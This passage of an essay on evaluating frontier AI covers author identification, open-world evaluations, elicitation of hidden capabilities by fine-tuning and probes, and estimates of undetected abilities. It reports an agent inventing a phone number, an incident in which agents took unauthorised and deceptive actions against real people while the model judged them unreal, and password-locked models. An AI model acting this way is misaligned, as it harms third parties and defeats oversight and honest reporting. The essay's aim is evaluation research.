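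People on AI forums cite truesight, a model's ability to infer who wrote a text, as an argument for less structured testing. Most evaluations give a model a specific task in a specific setting, and they usually test a version trained to be a helpful assistant. Such a model is unlikely to guess unprompted who is talking to it. People noticed the ability in looser settings, such as when they asked a model to continue a draft and it named the author.

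Supporters of open-ended exploration compare it with Jane Goodall's fieldwork. Goodall spent years living near wild chimpanzees and recording as much of their behaviour as she could. An experiment gives a more reliable answer to a particular question, but long observation is more likely to turn up something nobody had thought to ask about. Experimenters might eventually have made the same discoveries, but with AI models the delay could matter because developers may release several stronger models before anyone asks the right question.

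A model that recognises writers could do harm, even if the ability seems unimpressive and harmless. If it could link someone's private account to their real name, it could help another person deceive or threaten them. Evaluators can write a test for this risk, but only after someone thinks of it, which is the argument for open-ended observation.

### From anecdotes to a measurement

*Truesight* argues that striking stories show that an ability is possible but do not measure it. A model might identify an author because the text mentions their employer or has a distinctive signature, or because the model saw the text during training. The post proposes tests that mask names, standardise formatting, paraphrase the text, and use writers whose work has never appeared online. It also recommends forced-choice questions, because a model may have a good idea who the writer is but decline to speculate.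 An evaluator who relies on what the subject volunteers could miss the ability, as with the blindsight patient DB.

The stories from 2026 show why controls are needed. In April, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that Claude Opus 4.7 could identify her from unpublished writing, including work from her schooldays and in genres she had never published in. She found this by pasting in unpublished drafts, one of the tests she routinely runs on new models. She already suspected what to look for and was using something like a small private battery.

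Other people got mixed results. *Claude knows who you are* reports that the same model identified another writer from part of a blog post, but not from much shorter extracts. After Anthropic released Opus 4.8, *Claude doesn't know who you are* reported that the new model refused far more often and, when it did guess, never identified the author of that post. One commenter found that Opus 4.8 recognised their writing in one text but failed on another after four rounds of persuasion. Readers disagreed about whether the new model had lost the ability, had learned not to use it, or was worse in general, and a few informal trials cannot settle the question.

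*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) provides a much better measurement. The researchers gave models one text at a time and asked who wrote it. The models had no web access, no list of candidates and no other samples of the author's writing. The largest test used 15,136 anonymous reviews written by 3,342 people for ICML 2020, a machine learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorised the answers. One of the researchers had helped run the conference and could check the answers against its records.

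Claude Fable 5.2 named the right person for 55.4% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.8%, Gemini 4 Argon 37.7%, GPT-6.1 Sol 22.3% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 5.4%. Even random guessing from the list of reviewers would be right only about 0.03% of the time.

The ability extended beyond conference reviews. On texts published after its training data ended, Fable 5.2 named at least one author of 46% of papers on language processing. It also gave the correct username for 31% of Reddit comments, and for 69% of comments by people who had posted more than 500 times in the past year. When it reported a confidence of at least 25%, it was right 87% of the time.

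These results confirm part of what the anecdotes suggested, but the models mostly recognised people whose writing they had probably seen before. Opus 5.5 correctly attributed 92% of the stories by writers it claimed to know well, 20% of those by writers it rated moderately familiar, and none of the 91 by writers it did not know. Desai and colleagues also had AI paraphrase the texts, but this only partly hid who wrote them, because the models used clues in the content as well as the style. The study therefore measures how well models identify known writers, not how well they can infer a stranger's job or native language.

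It also shows how elicitation can affect the result. Fable 5.2's accuracy rose from 8% at the lowest reasoning effort to 38% at the highest for Reddit users it rated as only a little familiar. For very familiar users, it barely changed, from 88% to 89%. An evaluator who tested only the less familiar users at low effort would have found a weak ability.

Once people suspected that models could recognise authors, they needed only a fixed set of texts with a recorded answer for each to measure it. Earlier batteries missed the ability because none of them gave models anonymous texts by real people and asked who wrote them, although conferences had held the necessary answer keys for years.

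### Open-world evaluations

Researchers have begun to make observation more systematic. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "open-world evaluation" for a long, messy task, usually in a real setting. Evaluators run the task only a few times and closely read the logs of what the subject did, rather than relying on a single score. Humans may step in when the subject hits an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test, such as a check that blocks automated users. Earlier examples include AI agents that ran a small shop and built a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a computer can run.

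In their own first test, Kapoor and colleagues asked an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 to develop a simple iPhone app and publish it on the App Store. They cared less about the programming than about the bureaucracy, which included a privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent built and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. Humans intervened five times, but only once because of a mistake by the agent, which had lost track of where to find its login details.

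Apple published the app, so the test succeeded by its main criterion. The logs also showed two behaviors that this criterion would have missed. When a form required a phone number, the agent invented one instead of asking for help. While it waited for Apple's decision, it also cut the running cost of checking from $35 to $3 an hour by passing the job to secondary agents and keeping shorter notes, although nobody had asked it to save money.

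The invented number is mainly evidence of a propensity, since any language model can make up a phone number. The cost saving is better evidence of a capability, because the agent noticed and fixed an inefficiency in its own work. The evaluators learned this without having written a test for it.

Kapoor and colleagues recognise that small samples limit what they can conclude. One success proves that the agent can publish an app under these conditions, but not that it can do so reliably. An agent that succeeds only 5% of the time could still pass a single trial. Open-world evaluations are also hard to repeat exactly, because websites change and other groups may intervene differently.

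Evaluators can still miss important things in the logs. The record of a long task can run to hundreds of millions of tokens, so they often need AI tools to search it, and those tools can miss things too. Kapoor and colleagues monitored the agent daily but found the invented phone number only in a later review. They recommend publishing logs so that others can look for what the first readers missed. This helps most when the new readers have different knowledge or better instruments, as with the X-ray archives that researchers later used to study race.

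### When the first sign is outside the test

Sometimes the first evidence comes from a system unrelated to the evaluation. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing whether AI agents could solve a cybersecurity challenge. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers from one of the testing systems. The evaluators examined the agent's activity, found that it had taken unauthorised action against real people outside the test, and stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert.

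AISI then reviewed all 122 runs of the challenge, using automated transcript searches and expert reading. It found 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of the runs, including attempts to deceive people, but no evidence of resulting harm. AISI had not expected behaviour this extensive and severe. A score for solving the challenge would not have revealed it, because the score recorded only whether an agent reached the goal.

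The alert was partly luck, because it came from general security monitoring rather than a system designed to watch the evaluation. An agent that behaved just as badly without causing unusual traffic might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI has since begun introducing real-time monitoring of evaluations.

The incident also led to controlled research. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations to study Claude Mythos 5, the model responsible for 17 of the 19 actions. In these simulations, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also often acted against them in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Other companies' models gave similar results. The original transcripts showed that the behaviour had occurred,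 but researchers needed repeated trials to establish that it was common under these conditions and not confined to one model.

AISI is also auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Such an audit needs full transcripts, because nobody could find this behaviour in a table of scores.

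## Can fine-tuning or inspection of a model's internals reach abilities that prompts do not?

A transcript shows only what a model did, so even a perfect audit would miss an ability that none of the prompts elicited. Evaluators who have the model's parameters can also train it a little further, or read and alter its internal activity while it runs.

### Abilities that ordinary prompts reached late or never

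Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, found an early example in small image generators. They trained the models on pictures of large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for a small blue circle, which the models had never seen. A model can reliably draw one only if it has learned to control colour and size separately.

The researchers tracked learning in what they call concept space, where each axis stands for one property of the picture. For a model's attempts at a small blue circle, one axis is the share that come out blue and the other is the share that come out small. A classifier judged the pictures, and each model traced a path through the space during training. The models learned a property faster when it changed the pictures more visibly. When size was the more striking difference, early attempts came out small but red. Later, the path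 turned sharply towards the corner where every circle is both small and blue.

Park and colleagues suspected that by this turn, a model could already control the two properties separately, even though it still drew the wrong picture. They saved copies of a model during training and asked each copy for a small blue circle in three ways. The first was an ordinary prompt. The second added the component for "blue" to the model's internal representation of the request. The third, which they call overprompting, exaggerated the colour in the request by changing its red, green and blue values from (0.4, 0.4, 0.6) to (0.3, 0.3, 0.7).

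In all five training runs, the internal change and overprompting worked from about 6,000 training steps. Ordinary prompts worked only from about 8,000 steps, and in some runs they kept failing. The internal change did not produce small blue circles earlier in training, so it must have relied on something the model learned in the meantime and not simply added the blue itself. The researchers also took the part of a finished model that processes requests and put it into earlier copies. These hybrids began to succeed at about the same point in training as the internal change and overprompting did. The last thing the model learned was therefore probably how to connect a request to a skill it already had.

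Park and colleagues trained a model on photographs of celebrities, leaving out women wearing hats. Ordinary prompts still failed to produce images of women wearing hats after two million training steps, while changing the model's internal representation produced them from about 500,000 steps onward.

From these results, they propose that generative models in general acquire hidden capabilities suddenly, and that ordinary prompts may not bring them out. The experiments are a narrow basis for this claim. Most used artificial pictures with two or three independent properties, whereas real concepts often depend on one another. Overprompting is still a kind of prompting, so the circle experiment shows that ordinary prompts failed, not that all prompts would have. The researchers also knew which ability they were looking for, since they needed a direction for "blue" to add and a classifier to recognise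 the result.

Altering internal activity has been less successful in language models. In *The Elicitation Game*, researchers trained models to show certain capabilities only when given a password, then tried to bring them out without it. Fine-tuning was the most effective method, and worked examples in the prompt did fairly well. Activation steering, which adds a direction to the model's internal activity much as Park and colleagues did, was not effective. This doesn't refute Park and colleagues' hypothesis, because a deliberately locked ability may differ from one that training has not yet connected to prompts. But it does suggest that evaluators should not rely on steering alone.

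### How little training is enough?

Two models with identical scores can respond very differently to the same training. *Target-Independent Micro-Interventions for Predicting Training Response Across Language-Model Families* (2026) proves that if their true gains are *r* and *r*′, any method that predicts gains from the original scores alone will be wrong by at least |*r* − *r*′|/2 for at least one model. Suppose both models score 40%, and a short course of training raises one by 30 points and the other by 2. The method must predict the same gain for both, and its best guess, 16 points, is wrong by 14 each time. Identical battery scores therefore cannot show which model is closer to having an ability, but a small amount of training might.

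*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, examines how small that amount can be. The study treats elicitation as fine-tuning under an information limit. It measures the gap between a model's score before fine-tuning and its score after training all its parameters, then measures how much of that gap closes when only a few randomly chosen parameters are trained. For example, if the two scores were 40% and 80%, a model that reached 60% would have closed half the gap.

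Training 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of it, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%. The share recovered followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve as the number of trained parameters grew, across tasks, model sizes and model families. These parameter counts are upper limits, since a better choice of parameters might recover as much with fewer.

Such a small change suggests that the model already had the ability, because a few parameters cannot store much. At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 200 bytes, about as much as two lines of text. That is too little to teach a model algebra, but it could be enough to get the model to use algebra it has already learned.

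Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went further. They froze a model's weights and trained a few numbers, *v*₁ to *v*ᵤ, that adjust many layers at once. Each weight matrix *W* becomes

*W*′ = *W* + *U*Σ(*v*₁*P*₁ + … + *v*ᵤ*P*ᵤ)*V*ᵀ,

where *U*, Σ and *V* describe the strongest directions in *W* itself, and the *P*s are fixed random matrices. Training can therefore only recombine directions that are already prominent in the model.

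With 13 trained parameters, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rose from 76% to 91% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and with 120 it reached 95%. Thirteen parameters take up 208 bits, or less than 0.03 bits for each of the 7,500 training problems, so they can't have stored the answers. When the model was trained on harder problems, training 196 parameters produced 87% of the gain from training all 7.6 billion, averaged over six mathematics benchmarks.

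These results came from reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own solutions and learns from whether the final answer is right. When the researchers trained the model to imitate written solutions instead, it reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120. The researchers suggest that imitation uses some of the limited capacity to learn wording that doesn't help the model get the answer right. An evaluator who tried only imitation might have concluded that the model was much further from solving the problems than it was.

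### When a small change proves little

Producing an ability by training only a few parameters does not, on its own, prove that the ability was already present. *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that could not read handwritten digits before training. Training 1,912 numbers, which a fixed random map turned into all 6,634 of the network's parameters, brought it to about 90% accuracy, compared with 93% from training every parameter directly. Still, 1,912 is over a quarter of 6,634, whereas 13 is a minute fraction of 7.6 billion.

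The training may also have changed something other than the ability. A model might already work out the right answer but write it in a form that the scoring program rejects, and training might fix only the form. Morris and colleagues suggest that their model may have had the knowledge it needed and lacked only the right style, such as writing longer solutions. They also note that Qwen models may have seen similar problems in pretraining. Llama models responded less to the training and barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

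The size of the gap also depends on how well evaluators test the untrained model. Morris and colleagues compare their 91% with a starting score of 76%, but elsewhere they cite 88.2% for the same untrained model on the same benchmark. Measured from 88.2%, the gain is about 3 points instead of 15. Some harder benchmarks left more room for improvement. On AMC23, a set of competition problems, the score rose from 30% to 54.5% with 13 trained parameters.

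Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose counting the information a model absorbs, rather than the parameters that hold it. Just before the model trains on example *i*, the researchers record how surprising the right answer is to it. The cost is ℓᵢ = −log₂ *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that answer. A right answer with a probability of one half costs 1 bit, and a certain one costs nothing. If *L* is the finished model's average cost on new examples, the excess description length over *n* examples is

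EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − *nL*.

Some invented cases with 1,000 yes-or-no questions show how this works. Each model starts by guessing.

| What happens in training | Cost during training | Finished model's cost on 1,000 new questions | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| One example is enough, then every answer is right | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| The model improves steadily until the end | About 500 bits | 0 bits | About 500 bits |
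| The answers are random, so there is nothing to learn | 1,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 0 bits |

The first two models score the same as each other both before and after training, but the first probably had the skill already. In experiments across several model families, *Bits That Count* found that when a model already had the knowledge, a few bits from a single example could often produce much of its best performance. Teaching a new ability to the same level took orders of magnitude more information. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* similarly found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to fully bring out a planted capability.

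However, a low EDL may also mean that the skill is easy to learn. A model can learn to always answer "yes" from very little information, even if it had no such habit before. Han and colleagues used a comparison with a model that lacked the earlier learning to separate revealing a visual ability from teaching it, and the same comparison matters here.

*Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* comes close to such a comparison. Training on just 29 worked solutions from another model, DeepSeek-R1, greatly improved the reasoning of the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. The same kind of training did little for the 1.5- and 7-billion-parameter versions, or made them worse. The 29 solutions therefore cannot have contained the whole skill. But the larger model may simply learn faster, so this is weaker evidence than a comparison between models of equal size.

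Fine-tuning still needs most of a measurement channel. Barnett and Thiergart pointed out that nobody can supply training examples of a skill that no person has. Reinforcement learning requires less because the evaluator only has to recognise success, not demonstrate it. But someone must still choose a task that requires the ability and a rule that rewards it. The colour-blind examiner could not use reinforcement learning to bring out colour matching without a filter or an answer key.

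### Reading internal states

An internal probe can work without the model's reply. To build one, researchers record the model's internal state, a long list of numbers, for many inputs with known labels. They then train a simple classifier, often a weighted sum of those numbers, to predict the label, and test it on new inputs.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) used internal probes to test whether Llama 3.1 8B registers which outside capabilities a request calls for. Three yes-or-no distinctions divided the requests into eight classes. The probes placed 94% of 920 test requests in the right class, based on the model's internal state before it began its reply.

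A readout of a model's internal states can be more accurate than the model's answers. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026), six models had to count how many times an item appeared in a mixed sequence. When they had to answer immediately, their accuracy fell to between 10% and 48% at some counts that they handled reliably in simpler sequences. An external readout of their internal states was within one of the correct count more often than the models' answers were exactly correct. This comparison favours the readout by accepting its near misses, but in three of the six models the readout was also exactly correct more often than the answers were.

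A trained internal probe needs labels, so someone must already have the concept. *Structured but Silent* specified the eight classes, and its probes could not have reported a ninth. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* applied probes to a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game. The probes showed that its network nevertheless represented many human chess concepts, but they could not find a concept for which people had no label.

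Failing to find a distinction proves even less. Under the partition theory, an evaluator can establish only the differences it perceives, and Mahran applies this limit to internal probes. Let *φ*(*x*) be the model's internal state on input *x*, and *p* the probe's reading of that state. If *p*(*φ*(*x*)) and *p*(*φ*(*y*)) differ, the two states must differ, but the states may still differ when the readings are the same.

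For example, suppose two inputs produce the states (3, 1) and (3, 5), and the internal probe reads only the first number. It returns 3 for both, although the model represents the inputs differently. Real internal probes discard far more information. A probe that computes one weighted sum from a state of 4,000 numbers gives the same reading for every state with that sum. An internal probe can prove that a distinction is absent from the state only if it preserves all of the state's information.

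### Features without labels

Unsupervised methods look for structure in internal states without being told what to find. A common one is the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild each state as a sum,

*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *fₘdₘ*,

where the *d*s are fixed directions, the *f*s say how strongly each one is present, and most of the *f*s are zero for any given input. Because only a few directions can be active at once, each tends to settle on something that recurs in the data. Researchers call these features.

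The method returns a list of numbered features, and someone still has to work out what each one means. People usually look at the inputs that activate a feature most and guess what they have in common. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) instead uses an AI agent that considers several explanations of a feature at once. The agent writes pairs of prompts to distinguish between the explanations, then revises the explanations that fail.

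*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) found no correlation between how well vision models perform and how well people can interpret their features. People were most confident about DINOv2's features, but DINOv2 ranked among the least interpretable models on two of the study's measures. Confidence in a description of a feature is therefore not good evidence that the description is correct.

### New chess concepts from AlphaZero

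Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts that earlier internal probes could not have found. Because they also tested whether people could learn these concepts, their study is the clearest case so far of a new measurement channel built from a model's internals.

Before it moves, AlphaZero looks ahead along many possible lines of play. For each position, the researchers compared the line it preferred with worse lines it had considered. They looked for a direction *v* in the network's internal space that was more strongly present along the preferred line. In symbols, they required

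*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ

at each move *t*, where *z*⁺ₜ is the internal state on the preferred line and *z*⁻ₜ the state on a worse one. Among the directions that met this condition, they chose the one with the smallest total weights, which leaves out most irrelevant detail. They reversed the inequality to find plans that avoid something. AlphaZero's own preferences replaced human labels, so nobody had to say what the plan was.

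This produced a great many candidates, which they filtered in two ways:

- **Can another player learn it?** They took an early version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the same moves as the final one in positions that illustrate the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. A useful concept should help more than training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
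- **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each direction from the patterns in grandmasters' games, and then from those in AlphaZero's games. They kept it only if AlphaZero's games always gave the closer match. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

Fewer than 2% of candidates would survive both filters. The novelty filter is approximate because it compares concepts with the games people have played, not with everything they know. A plan that grandmasters understand but rarely get to use could pass as new.

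Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved a set of puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers never named or explained the concepts. In one position, most players would press an attack on the enemy king with a rook. AlphaZero instead pulls its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board, which is slow but the only way to keep its advantage.

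| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the participants went from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts tested, got worse on two and stayed the same on three. Schut and colleagues report that the average improvement was statistically significant, but call the study a proof of concept because it had only four participants.

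The main alternative explanation is that the grandmasters learned to expect strange moves and did not learn particular concepts. The researchers think this is less likely with players this experienced. They could have tested it by showing some grandmasters AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles, but they compared concept training with random positions only when the learner was a network. They also counted an answer as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move, so the score measures agreement with the program.

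AlphaZero's game results had already shown that it plays better than people before this study. As with the bats, people could see the success but not its basis. Chess also made the work unusually easy, because researchers could use the program's own search to tell which plans were better. The filters favoured concepts that a learner could pick up from a few examples, so the method would tend to discard those furthest from human understanding.

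### Unnamed patterns in medical data

In 2026, Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* applied similar methods to Pleiades, a model trained on human DNA that can help detect Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in the blood. The researchers expected the model to rely on methylation, a chemical marking of DNA already linked to the disease. Using internal probes, they found that it represented both methylation and the length of each fragment. They then used a sparse autoencoder and found that nine features accounted for most of the model's ability to detect the disease, and that all nine tracked fragment length.

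Goodfire built a simple classifier from fragment lengths alone. On 25 people from a separate study, its AUC was 0.78, compared with 0.55 for a similar classifier based on methylation. With so few people, the true value for fragment length could be from 0.56 to 0.95. Inspecting the model's internals also revealed an unexpected use for a familiar measurement rather than a new concept.

In *Glyph*, Holland, Kumar and colleagues (2026) came closer to finding something with no name. They used sparse autoencoders to extract 4,285 features from three models, which had processed abdominal CT scans, radiologists' reports and laboratory results from 14,652 patients. They then tested whether each feature predicted any of 141 diagnoses one to four years later.

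That made 604,185 combinations, and about 30,000 of them would pass the usual 5% test by luck. Holland and colleagues therefore divided 5% by the number of combinations and accepted only results with a probability below about 8 in 100 million. This left 4,463 links between a feature and a later diagnosis, involving 397 features. Of these links, 69.3% replicated in new patients at the same institution, and 74.3% replicated at a second site. At a third site, in another state, 54.7% of the links based on scans and reports replicated.

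Many of the features matched known warning signs, such as a scarred liver or hardened arteries. But radiologists' reports did not consistently mention nearly half of the scan features that predicted disease. The researchers could identify some of these by looking at the scans. For instance, scans that strongly activated feature I76 showed badly swollen, fluid-filled loops of bowel.

Holland and colleagues could not fully explain I87, a pattern around the liver and bile ducts. It predicted 96 of the 141 diagnoses, more than any other feature, and 93 of those links held up at the second site. After they adjusted for age, smoking, other features and similar factors, 52 remained. Patients with the pattern had more often had their gallbladder removed, but neither this nor the liver conditions they checked accounted for its predictions. They raise the possibility that the scan model has learned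 to recognise a sign of disease that medicine has not yet described.

The researchers could test I87 without anyone labeling it, because they used patients' later diagnoses from hospital records as labels instead. This improves on the studies of sex and race, which needed a recorded label for the very thing the network detected. But the researchers set aside the other 3,888 features because none was strongly enough linked to a higher risk of a recorded disease. Some of those features may be noise, and others may be real patterns in the body that the test missed because they are unrelated to any diagnosis on the list.

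A feature may also reflect how hospitals collect data rather than how disease works. *From Observation to Insight* (2026) argues that this is a basic limit of using such methods for science, because they interpret the model rather than the world. It describes promising results with protein models and more cautionary ones with single-cell models such as scGPT. *Discovery of a Hematopoietic Manifold in scGPT* (2026) is more optimistic and reports extracting from scGPT's internals a competitive algorithm for analysing how blood cells develop.

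The objection is less serious for someone evaluating the model itself. If I87 turned out to be a quirk of how hospitals scan certain patients, it would be a poor medical discovery, but the model would still be detecting a difference its designers never thought to test for.

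## How can evaluators estimate how much their tests miss?

A successful search for hidden abilities does not show how many remain. Ecologists who have trapped butterflies for a month have a similar problem when they want to know how many species in the forest they have not caught. They can estimate this from their catch, and evaluators can likewise use a record of the abilities they have observed to estimate how many they have missed.

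### Abilities that appear only once

Suppose an evaluator runs 1,000 open-ended trials and notes the ability that each one shows. Some abilities turn up many times, and 40 turn up exactly once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next trial will show a new ability is

*f*₁/*n* = 40/1,000 = 4%,

where *f*₁ is the number of abilities seen exactly once and *n* is the number of trials. To see why this works, take any one of the trials and ask whether it showed something that the other 999 did not. The answer is yes for exactly 40 of them, and the next trial will be in much the same position. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces the method to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, which grew out of code-breaking work with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

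The estimate assumes that the trials are independent and that the evaluator draws them all the same way. A search like ACD's, which steers away from tasks it has already tried, breaks this assumption, so its novelty rate needs more careful treatment. The evaluator must also be able to tell whether two trials show the same ability. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) points out that a program that counts paraphrases as separate items finds too many that appear only once, which makes the estimate too high. The estimate will be too low if the evaluator treats different abilities as the same one.

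*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a guarantee for the method that holds however common or rare the items are. With 1,000 trials, the estimate is guaranteed to be within about 16 percentage points of the truth with 95% probability. The error is usually much smaller, but guaranteeing that it is under two points takes about 65,000 trials.

Even an accurate figure of 4% does not show how many abilities are missing, because 40 abilities that each appear once in 1,000 trials would give the same figure as 4,000 that each appear once in 100,000. Chao's lower bound, a related formula, estimates the minimum number of unseen abilities as *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₂ is the number of abilities seen exactly twice. If *f*₂ is 20, at least 40 abilities are probably still unseen. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies Good–Turing methods to deployed machine learning systems, also counts situations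 that have occurred too rarely to support reliable performance. Evaluators could do the same for abilities, since seeing an ability once is not enough to measure it.

### How many theorems does a language model know?

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, used an extended version of Good–Turing to estimate how many theorems nine language models could name. They sent each model the same prompt, asking for 20 theorems, 30,000 times. They checked the names against Wikipedia and two mathematical reference sites, and merged any that led to the same page. Then they counted how many theorems each model had named once, twice, three times and so on.

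Let *n*₁, *n*₂ and *n*₃ be those counts. If the researchers ran the whole experiment a second time, the simplest prediction of how many new theorems would appear is

*n*₁ − *n*₂ + *n*₃ − *n*₄ + …

For example, if the counts are 100, 60, 30 and 10, the formula predicts 100 − 60 + 30 − 10 = 60 new theorems. Li and colleagues wanted a prediction for 100 times as many queries. The same formula then multiplies the counts by 100, −10,000, 1,000,000 and so on, so small chance differences in the data could drastically change the result. They used a smoothed version that shrinks the later terms and ignores theorems that came up more than a handful of times.

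GPT-4o named 702 theorems and the older GPT-3.5 named 868. But more of GPT-4o's theorems were rare, so its estimated total was higher, at 1,189 compared with 1,064. An evaluator who counted only the observed theorems would have ranked GPT-3.5 higher.

To check the method, Li and colleagues hid part of the data and predicted how many new theorems it contained. The predictions were close, but they extended to at most three times as many queries as the method was given, not 100 times. Alon Orlitsky and colleagues proved in 2016 that, in the worst case, no method can reliably extrapolate by a factor much larger than the logarithm of the sample size, which is about 13 here.

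Some of the totals are also implausible as measures of knowledge. The estimate was 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 1,331 for a Llama model with only 3 billion parameters. Claude probably kept listing the same famous theorems. The method estimates what one prompt would eventually draw out of a model, and a different prompt, such as asking about each theorem by name, could draw out far more. Li and colleagues note that a model can name a theorem without understanding it, and that their method would be hard to apply to proof techniques and other things a program cannot easily recognise and count.

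### Comparing what two teams find

To count the fish in a lake, ecologists catch some, mark them, release them, and later catch a second batch. If half of the second batch have marks, the first catch was probably about half of all the fish. This is the capture-recapture method, and two teams of evaluators can use it too. Suppose team A finds 60 abilities, team B finds 50, and 30 are on both lists. Team B found half of team A's abilities, so it probably finds about half of all abilities, and its 50 suggest a total of 100. In symbols,

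*N* ≈ *n*_A × *n*_B / *m* = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100,

where *m* is the overlap. The teams found 80 different abilities between them, which leaves about 20 unseen. The 95% range for the total is roughly 84 to 115, so the number unseen could be anywhere from 4 to 35.

This works only if the teams search independently and every ability is about equally easy to find, but real abilities vary greatly in how easy they are to find. Suppose a model has 50 easy abilities, which each team finds 90% of the time, and 50 hard ones, which each team finds 10% of the time. On average, each team will find 50 abilities, and about 41 will be on both lists. The formula then gives a total of 61. Together the teams have found 59 and missed 41, but they would conclude that they had missed only two.

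Teams that share tools, training and ideas about what a model might do tend to find the same easy things, which makes the formula's total too low. Using very different methods reduces this problem but can push the estimate too high. If one team studies only code and the other only pictures, their lists will barely overlap, and the formula will give far too high a total.

### What a clean result can show

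Evaluators often test for a particular ability and never see it. They can still put an upper limit on how often it appears by reversing Srivastava's calculation of how many random draws it takes to catch a rare input. An ability that appears in 1% of trials would show up at least once in 300 independent trials about 95% of the time, so if it never appears in 300 trials, its rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. For *n* trials, the limit is about 3/*n*.

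Test items are rarely independent, though. Many benchmarks contain families of similar prompts, which a model tends to pass or fail together. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1 within each, 300 prompts carry about as much information as 158 independent ones, and the limit rises to roughly 1.9%.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, asks how far such a result should change someone's mind. Kaur defines the "evidential ceiling" of an evaluation as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds between elevated and acceptable risk, given a limited testing budget. Suppose harmful outputs occur at rate *p*₁ if the risk is elevated and *p*₀ if it is acceptable. A clean result in *n* independent trials multiplies the odds of elevated risk by

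[(1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)]ⁿ.

The table applies this to an evaluator who starts with even odds, with the acceptable rate set at half the elevated rate. AdvBench, a well-known set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts, and Kaur uses 100,000 trials as an example of the most an evaluator could feasibly run.

| Elevated rate of harm | Chance of elevated risk after 520 clean trials | After 100,000 clean trials |
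|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 7% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 44% | Almost 0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 49% | 0.7% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 38% |

A small benchmark can therefore be good evidence about common problems, though even a very large one hardly helps with very rare ones. This is part of Kaur's argument against dismissing benchmarks. The results also apply only to the kind of input in the test. Kaur found that prompts in two popular safety benchmarks were about three times as similar to each other as to real users' questions, though the benchmark prompts may be closer to what an attacker would write.

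These calculations concern how often a model does something, not whether it can do it at all. Kaur notes that one reproducible success is strong evidence of a capability, but when successes are rare, finding none in a test is almost no evidence that the capability is absent.

Skilled testers can do much better than a fixed set of prompts. Suppose an expert team finds a dangerous ability in 90% of the models that have it and mistakenly reports it in 10% of those that don't. If the team reports nothing, the odds that the model has the ability fall by a factor of nine, so a 50% chance becomes 10%. But if the team also reported the ability in 90% of the models without it, its reports would provide no evidence either way. Each investigation also counts as only one trial, even if it involves hundreds of prompts, because the testers choose each prompt based on the last.

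### Abilities that no tester can find

All these estimates leave out abilities that no tester can perceive, because those abilities have zero chance of being found. Suppose the model in the capture-recapture example has another 50 abilities that neither team can perceive. The two lists, their overlap and the estimate of 100 would all stay the same. Good–Turing also misses such abilities, because they never appear on the record even once. In Kaur's formula, the chance of a report is the same whether or not the model has such an ability, so a clean result multiplies the odds by exactly 1, however many trials there are.

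The same is true of an ability that no test input calls on. The estimates can include an ability the tests didn't target if it affects the results and someone notices it. When a long search stops turning up anything new, the testers cannot tell from the data whether they have found nearly everything or only nearly everything their instruments can register.

Running more trials cannot separate the two. As Kaur observes, the rate in these formulas depends on the scoring rule as well as the model, so a more sensitive judge can make an undetectable problem detectable. A new kind of input can do the same.

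### Planting abilities for testers to find

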